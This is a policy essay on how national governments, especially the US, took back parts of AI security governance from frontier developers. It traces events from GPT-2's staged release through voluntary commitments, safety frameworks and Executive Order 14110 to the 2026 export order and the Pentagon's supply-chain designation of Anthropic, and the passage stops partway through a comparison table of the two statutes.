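# The return of the state in AI security governance

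## What it means for a state to govern AI security

AI security governance consists of the rules and decisions meant to keep people from stealing AI models or using them for serious harm, and to keep the models themselves from acting harmfully. From about 2019 to 2025, the companies that built the most capable models made most of these decisions. In 2026, national governments, above all the US government, began to make some of them.

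Two decisions that year show both arrangements. On 7 April, the American developer Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not generally release Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company itself made that decision and chose who could use the model: eleven partner organisations and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for every customer, and it did so.

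AI security governance concerns large-scale harm, often harm that no court could put right afterwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers' own risk frameworks cover only severe harm, and cites OpenAI's as representative, with its categories of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement. Much of AI law lies outside this field. Privacy law limits what personal data a company may collect, discrimination law deals with biased decisions about jobs or loans, and copyright law settles who may use whose work. The boundary between security and these other areas is not fixed. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (Mügge, 2023) describes a European dispute over remote biometric identification, in which privacy was the argument for a complete ban and law enforcement the argument for exceptions.

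Here, "state" means a national government and its agencies. The laws of US states, such as California and New York, are a separate matter.

### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Training one produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Theft of this file is a concern in its own right because anyone who obtains it and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to drop its safeguards.

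Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell hosted access. The customer sends a request, the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the customer receives only the answer. The developer can monitor use, refuse a customer or shut the service off. The June order could take effect so fast because customers had no copies of the models.

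Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download it and nobody can recall it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI at all include the release of catastrophically dangerous models, the spread of hardware, and continued progress in algorithms. Barnett adds that it may be impossible to know when that point arrives. This uncertainty is a reason to act early, but it also makes early action harder for officials to justify.

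Safeguards on a hosted model can fail too. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of it. The company suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It has an obvious interest in that view, but if it is right, a government that required models to be free of jailbreaks before release would be banning all new models.

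The flaws that Mythos Preview found in April were mostly zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers do not know about and so have not repaired, or "patched". Whoever finds one first can attack any exposed machine running the software until the maintainers write a patch and users install it. A model that finds zero-days is equally useful to attackers and defenders, so the order in which people get access to it becomes a security decision.

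### How a state can act

RAND, an American research institute, describes four ways to bring developers up to a security standard: standards that government enforces on high-risk developers, government authorisation of developers for federal use, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with shared intelligence and technical help. Governments also have tools that do not depend on a standard. A fuller list consists of asking, testing, buying, licensing, legislating, and owning or commandeering.

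The easiest way for a state to govern AI security is to ask companies for commitments. At Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to CSET, they promised to manage risks, hold themselves accountable and be open with outsiders, including governments. On 29 September 2026, company heads and President Donald Trump signed another such document at the White House. Görgen (2026) criticises this arrangement in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, pointing out that the "morally binding" commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

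A state can learn what a model can do by testing it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems for its first trends report in December 2025. Test results give officials grounds to use another instrument, but do not stop a release by themselves. In pre-release review, a government examines a model before the developer offers it to others, so officials have those grounds before release.

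A government that buys AI can control the supplier through the contract, which sets out what the supplier must do and makes payment depend on it (Johansen and Kruck 2025, *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*). A government can also threaten to withdraw its business. In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Contracts bind only firms that want the government's business, but a threat to a firm's other customers can also affect firms that don't.

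Licensing reverses the default by barring the developer from supplying a model until an official approves. The June order did this by requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use the two models. De facto licensing is a looser variant in which no law requires permission, but developers do not release models without it.

A legislature can set duties for every developer at once and name a body to enforce them, but the choice of body is in dispute. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress: one would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models, another would put a "kill switch" in private hands, and the third would give regulatory authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors.

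Finally, a government can buy shares in a developer, take it over, or use emergency powers to direct its work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and reports that Trump and other officials have favoured stakes in AI companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes pressure on both governments to pull developers closer to the state. It argues that as the claim that AI could do catastrophic damage becomes more believable, the case for American controls on China grows stronger, and China has more reason to conclude that American developers are in effect part of a national-security project.

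The order of this list suggests increasing force, but in practice the categories overlap. As RUSI's commentary observes, a company that has just lost government business is in a poor position to decline a "voluntary" test. A state's options also depend on geography. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) distinguishes states with frontier developers on their territory, which can treat the models as a national asset, from states that depend on those models. Dependent states can still set rules for their own markets, but they cannot seize weights held in another country.

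### Four questions to put to each instrument

Instruments with similar names can give a state very different powers. They can differ in who makes the decision, its legal basis, what happens if the developer refuses, and who can see or contest the decision.

In April, Anthropic made the decision. It needed no legal basis beyond a firm's ordinary freedom to choose its customers, and organisations outside the chosen group had no right of appeal. Private control can therefore also leave those affected without recourse. In June, a cabinet secretary made the decision by letter under a 2018 export law. Rasser calls the law's application to hosted models unsettled, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic replied that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

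Government access to AI models can take very different forms. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act publicly set out the AI Office's powers to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate those models. The American scheme of June 2026 relies on a voluntary offer and a classified threshold. This contrast is central to RUSI's commentary. On paper, the European power is stronger because it does not depend on an offer, but it is also easier to challenge.

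### Steering, expertise and threat

Political scientists had worked on the underlying problem before 2026, mostly with weapons and European regulation in mind. One of their concepts is the regulatory security state, which, according to Johansen and Kruck, buys what it needs from private firms and steers them through general rules and contract terms. A "positive" security state instead provides security with its own soldiers, laboratories and staff. Mügge traces the rise of the regulatory security state to the spread of privately owned digital technology, and argues that the state's disadvantage in AI is permanent because knowing what earlier systems could do is not enough to understand current ones.

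Genschel and Jachtenfuchs (2023), in *The security state in Europe*, object that rules work only when backed by a state with power and political authority, and that the regulatory style flourished in Europe during unusually calm decades. The June order supports the first point. Anthropic disputed the reasoning in the letter but obeyed anyway, which the government's power to punish explains much better than its expertise does.

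Competence–control theory addresses why governments keep changing their methods. *Competence versus control* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that governments do most of their governing through intermediaries. A capable intermediary is hard to control because its ability to help or cause trouble gives it leverage. Tighter control, however, tends to weaken the capability that made the intermediary worth using, so a government cannot maximize both.

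Johansen and Kruck apply this to American work on autonomous weapons. They argue that two pressures together predict a government's method. Fast technological change pushes it to leave private experts free, while rivalry with another power pushes it to take charge.

| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main method of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990s | moderate | moderate | building capacity jointly with firms |
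| 2000s to mid-2010s | strong | moderate | soft regulation: voluntary codes, little enforcement |
| Mid to late 2010s | moderate | strong | building capacity inside the state |
| Early 2020s | strong | strong | hard regulation: binding rules, monitoring, sanctions |

Their measures include military budgets (the United States spent about 13 times as much as China in the 1990s and 3.7 times as much in 2015), patent counts and the computing power used in training. The shifts do not follow the party in power. The effort to build state capacity peaked under Trump's first administration, and hard regulation came under Joe Biden, although Democrats are no more hostile to state capacity than Republicans. This is useful for understanding 2026, when an administration that Rasser describes as firmly against AI regulation shut down two leading models.

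The third row of the table is the least convincing. The case for "moderate" change rests largely on a plateau in patents, yet those years include 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The theory also predicts that one method will prevail at a time, but in 2026 a legally binding export order in June was followed by a promise without sanctions in September. The paper's more modest prediction, that no arrangement satisfies for long, fits 2026 better.

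Securitisation is the process by which a subject comes to count as a security matter. In RUSI's commentary, the term means recasting an issue as an existential threat, urgent enough to justify exceptional measures by a narrow circle outside ordinary politics. Mügge uses it more loosely, for any case in which the security view of a technology prevails over others, such as individual rights or economic gain. On both accounts, a technology's place on the security agenda is partly the result of politics. Mügge also warns that when officials cannot judge a technology for themselves, any plausible story about its dangers gives companies more room to shape the rules.

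The concept does not address whether a threat is real. Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention but objects to a few people making decisions on terms nobody else can see. Fidler and Kristoffersen similarly worry that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. A zero-day in an operating system is dangerous whatever anyone calls it, but whether the danger warrants a secret threshold, a published one or neither requires a separate argument.

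### In what sense the state returned

*Technology as Statecraft* (Hu, Zhang and Galligan, 2025) describes a "return of state-making" in AI, in which international rivalry drives governments to strengthen their powers to coerce, tax, deliver services and gather information, as it did in earlier periods of state formation. Whether the state has regained a position it once held over computing firms is a separate question.

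The state held a strong position in early computing. American and Soviet defence ministries funded the field heavily from the start, as Mügge notes. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, describes the early internet as a state project. It grew out of ARPANET, a Defense Department network that began in 1969. DARPA, the department's research agency, set the research agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols, and universities built the foundations. When private firms arrived in force in the early 1990s, they built on a public design, and the state could still exert influence through regulation, standards and procurement.

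DARPA also paid for AI research. Its Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and fell short of its aims, but according to Johansen and Kruck, DARPA's later funding helped bring about the breakthroughs in deep learning, the method behind current models. Private laboratories built the frontier models with private capital. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a Stanford count that Kim cites. The US government had no earlier control over the frontier models to return to.

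Telecommunications may be the nearer precedent. Private companies built the networks, and governments first regulated them, then demanded access for national security. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes from such cases that governments end up with authority over the security applications of every technology that has both civilian and military uses and materially changes the balance of state power. This rule is difficult to test because a government's decision to take control is part of the evidence that a technology materially changed that balance.

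In April 2026 Kim concluded that governments were absent from the foundations of AI and had lost both influence over it and sight of where it was going. The June letter soon provided a counterexample to her claim about influence. Her claim about sight is stronger, because although US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, the finding that prompted the order reportedly came from security researchers at Amazon.

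The state was also present between the early internet and 2026, as developers worked under its laws throughout. In the early 2020s the US government barred exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that the next administration dropped a wider rule on the spread of AI but kept and adapted the chip controls. According to the same work, governments had left developers to decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. In 2026 the US government sought a say in when models are released and who may use them afterward.

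## 2019 to 2025: developers set the terms

Developers had made those decisions alone since February 2019, when OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, declined to publish a language model it had trained. AI researchers at the time commonly posted their code and trained models with their papers and rarely treated publication as a security question.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Given a few opening lines, it could continue in coherent English for a page or more, though even on familiar topics it managed this only about half the time. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive,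 biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped to gain time for a discussion of the risks.

In May 2019 OpenAI, which had refused to release its full model, adopted a staged release procedure. It would publish larger versions one at a time, watch for harm after each, and share the largest ones early with selected AI and security researchers. MIT Technology Review put the February version at 8% of the full model's size and a later one at roughly a quarter. Before releasing the May version, the company considered how easily people could use it to produce convincing text, how soon others would build something similar, and whether anyone was already misusing such models.

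The full model came out that November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, people in a Cornell survey gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next size down. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other groups had meanwhile released larger models, so withholding this one longer would have achieved very little.

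These results cannot show whether the staged release worked, because the danger may never have been serious. The episode mattered more for who made the decisions. OpenAI chose the model sizes, the release dates, the partners and which evidence counted. It urged governments to track AI capabilities more systematically, but it did not ask any of them for permission to release the model, and no government claimed the authority to grant it.

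The method also depended on the developer keeping the weights private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, which leaked after 12 days. Another weakness was that the developer picked its own testers, who might appear to risk losing access if they published unflattering results. Partly for this reason, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide who got early access, but no government set up such a board.

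### The commitments to the White House

In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached a hundred million users in under two months, and governments began to pay closer attention. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a database copy of the official fact sheet, lists their eight promises. In the four that bear directly on security, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights against theft, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The other four covered labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social harms, and work on problems such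 as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as an "important bridge to government action", and the companies said they would keep to them until regulation covered the same issues. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), welcomed the commitments as a first step but said they had to lead to binding rules.

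Nobody in government had the job of checking whether the companies kept their word. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each one. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

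A zero here means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, not that a company did nothing. Firms have good reasons not to publish details of their defences against spies, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all, so the 17% is weak evidence of poor security. But it is good evidence that two years after the promise, the public could not tell whether most of the companies had kept it. That is a serious gap, because preventing the theft of weights is the part of the bargain a national government might care about most.

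The original promises also had a narrow scope. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then available, including GPT-4. In September the White House reworded the promises for the new signatories to cover models more powerful than each company's own best.

### How a company safety framework works

The companies' own safety frameworks were more specific. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks clause by clause.

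A typical framework starts with a route to disaster, such as a novice using a model to make a biological weapon. The company then sets a capability threshold, which is the ability a model would need for that route to become realistic. It tests its models for that ability, often both during training and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards before going further, with tighter security around the weights and measures such as filters that stop customers from extracting dangerous help. Most frameworks say the company will hold back the release if the safeguards are not ready, and eight of the twelve also set conditions for halting development.

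Under OpenAI's framework, when safeguards are required depends on a model's capability. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company intends to release it.

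| Company | Example of a threshold | What follows | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (2025 version) | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | Stronger security and release safeguards | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Microsoft | Model gives an expert meaningful help with a new weapon of this kind | Company must bring the risk down to "medium" or "low" | Executive officers or their delegates |
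| Meta | Model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Company stops development | A leadership team |
| Amazon | Model crosses a "critical" threshold in weapons, hacking or automated AI research | Safeguards before public release | Senior leadership |

In each case the company sets the threshold, arranges the tests, judges the results and approves the release. Outside checks are limited. Anthropic's 2025 version provided for a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. OpenAI promised independent testing if it judged that a release warranted it and if testing was "available and feasible". Google DeepMind said it would "aim" to inform governments if a model posed a material public danger that the company had not dealt with.

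The frameworks also leave out part of the reasoning behind their thresholds and safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a threshold and its safeguard make sense only as a pair. To justify them, a company has to state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and show that the safeguard keeps the risk from a model that reaches the threshold below that limit. All twelve companies scored under 25% on stating such a limit. Without one, an outsider can confirm that a company followed its rule but can't tell whether the rule was strict enough.

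Across 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median score among twelve companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Low scores are unsurprising because the older industries had decades to develop their methods, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall came from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already adopted.

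A company can also rewrite its framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A new version in February 2026 dropped the unilateral pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a lead author of the rewrite acknowledged that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and held the company responsible for that impression. The company and its readers had understood its best-known promise differently, and no outside body had the authority to settle what it meant. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years. Some revisions added checks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust,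 which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both came to rely on the frameworks, so legislators could turn a company's description of its own practice into a legal duty.

### Why states held back

Governments had little expertise of their own, so an official who wanted to question a release had to get most of the facts from the company making it. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* traces how research moved into companies. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 nearly all the significant ones came from industry. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry, up from about 20% two decades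 earlier.

Governments also feared driving investment away. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if its rules proved too strict (Reuters, cited in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). This fear is rational for a small country, which has little influence over where companies build models. Larger states faced the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described about half a century ago. A new technology is easy to control at first, when a government knows too little about its harms to justify acting, but control has become slow and expensive by the time the harms are clear.

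The belief that regulation would let China take the lead in AI spread after 2022, and by 2025 it dominated American policy. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The following month, OpenAI told the US government that it faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". Both companies may have been right, but they stood to gain from lighter rules, so their claims need independent evidence.

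Lack of expertise was probably the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. Britain assembled a credible team of model testers in about a year once ministers decided to pay for one. The fears about investment and China were harder to remove because each government's answer depended on what others would do.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the first binding federal duties aimed specifically at frontier developers. Its reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. Biden used it here only to collect information.

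According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies developing the largest models, or showing an intent to develop them, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and any measures taken in response.

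Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The threshold is the total over the whole training run, like the distance on a car's odometer. A common approximation for language models is

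C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass 10^26.

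A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take nearly four months to perform 10^26 operations. The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, based on speed. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

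Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25. By that estimate, GPT-4, the best-known frontier model when Biden signed the order, used only a fifth of the operations needed to reach the threshold, which was written for the next generation of models.

Regulators would rather measure what a model can do, but they often cannot find that out until after training. They can know the amount of computing beforehand, and a threshold based on it applies only to the handful of companies that can afford so much. But computing power is only a stand-in for danger. If developers find more efficient methods, they can build an equally capable model that stays below a fixed threshold. The threshold also doesn't distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at writing poems.

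The order gave officials information but no power to stop a release. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results only of tests it had chosen to run. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but did not finish it before the change of president. The order was still a real change, because governments had previously learned of new frontier models when developers announced them or chose to mention them in advance.

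### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year with an initial £100 million. The American institute was part of NIST, which writes technical standards and is not a regulator.

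Neither institute had a legal right to access developers' models. Britain relied on promises. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

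Under these terms, a developer could refuse access or offer it too late for the results to affect a release. The institutes had to stay useful and discreet to keep being invited, which is close to the problem the proposed staged release board was meant to solve. In return, they gained a deeper practical knowledge of how frontier models behave than a reporting form could provide. They also made available for the testing classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that no company could easily obtain itself. The agreements suited both sides because neither had to concede the right to decide if they disagreed.

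### What changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which describes the earlier policies as barriers to innovation (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to find every action taken under the old order that stood in the way of American AI "dominance", to suspend, revise or rescind it, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The legal duty to report large training runs ended, while the voluntary commitments of 2023 remained formally in place.

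In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Technology secretary Peter Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. Its access to models still depended on agreement with the developers.

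The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* describes a remit focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and a new task of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In 2024 the institute's first director had described a broader programme that included watermarks for AI-generated content. The agency would still test models and negotiate voluntary agreements with developers, and its main role appeared "more or less the same", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

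The action plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July. Most of it was about removing rules, building data centres, encouraging open-weight models and selling American AI abroad. It placed no new duties on developers, but it recommended that CAISI work with them, and with agencies with expertise in weapons and hacking, to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. It also recommended that CAISI examine Chinese models for vulnerabilities and foreign influence.

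### Deregulation, or a turn to national security?

Legally, 2025 was a year of deregulation in the United States. The federal government abolished its only binding reporting duty for frontier developers and did not replace it. If the administration had already been planning security controls on models, it would probably have kept the reports on who held the weights and how they guarded them, since those reports would have been among the first things it needed.

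The security reading fits the changes to the institutes better than the deregulation reading does, because both governments kept their testers and steered them towards weapons and hacking. Britain had no binding rules on frontier models to repeal, so "deregulation" hardly describes its institute's change of name. Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", and noted a contradiction in Lutnick's statement, which promised both to free innovators from national-security standards and to hold them to such standards.

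The turn to security began before 2025. Belfield attributes the rules of 2023 and 2024 to governments' fear that new models would help people make cyberweapons and biological weapons. Biden's order used a defence law to require reporting on those same dangers. In 2025 the US government dropped much of the work outside security, including work on bias and misinformation, and removed the only legal duty that supported the security work. The remaining testing centre had a narrower subject and no powers of its own.

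The evidence fits an administration that disliked regulation, made an exception for weapons and hacking, and had no plan for what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous. That exception became important later. Executive Order 14409, signed in 2026, treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and it selects models by their hacking ability instead of the computing power used to train them.

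### Would rules have handed the lead to China?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind the 2025 changes that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and that winning will make it secure. He accepts that AI poses real security problems and asks whether deregulation solves them. He argues that it does only if a lead gained by going faster lasts, regulation slows developers down substantially, and the country that gets ahead without safeguards ends up safer.

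On the first point, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that drops its safeguards gains a few months and may lose the safeguards for good. On the second, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He draws on environmental regulation, which a review of the research found to have generally small effects on competitiveness. On the third, he describes growing dangers, from cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda to biological weapons and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. A country that removes its own safeguards is exposed to all of these, whoever is ahead. He uses the term "mutually assured deregulation" for what happens when every country reasons the same way.

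The best reply uses the speed of diffusion against Abiri's argument. If a dangerous ability spreads to other countries within months, rules in one country delay only the developers who obey them, and the ability arrives anyway. Each government might prefer that all of them be careful and still refuse to be the only careful one. On this view, Abiri has made a good case for an agreement between countries but a weaker one for a country acting alone.

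A short lead can also be useful. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, defenders could look for flaws before attackers had a comparable model, but only because the leading developer was willing to give them that chance. The nine-to-two-percent figure does not establish how large such a lead is, since it comes from a general comparison, and models that differ little overall could differ a lot in hacking. The environmental evidence is also hard to apply to AI, because a car maker can absorb a year's delay much better than a company whose best model may be out of date in six months.

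How much the race argument justifies depends on the rule. If a country's developers are six months ahead, a two-week security test before release would use up about 8% of the lead, while a six-month licensing process would use up all of it. Order 14110 caused far less delay than even the two-week test would, because it required reports from a few very large companies and let them release their models without waiting for an answer. Belfield expected the cost of complying with such rules to be a small fraction of the cost of building a frontier model. The race argument can therefore support keeping security rules few and fast, but it gives little support to revoking the order in January 2025, which saved developers almost no time and ended the government's only legal right to know what they were building.

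## Early 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the power to compel

After January 2025 the US government had no regulatory powers aimed at frontier developers, but it was an important customer. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, tried to use its position as a customer to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute tested how far a government can use its purchasing power to override a developer's rules, and what else it can do if the developer refuses.

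### The contract and the two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through other contractors' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

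Anthropic set looser terms for this work than for its ordinary customers. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked the model to do and had no technical way to block a forbidden use.

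In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and the Pentagon asked to be allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons but gave up most of the others. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. On autonomous weapons, he said Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

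On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

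At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

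Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk analysis afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said they were "very close". According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the US government had never before applied such a designation to an American company.

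### How a designation works

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 out of concern that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack, and it is now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act by petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Challenges under section 3252 start in an ordinary district court, so Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

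| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply-chain act (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
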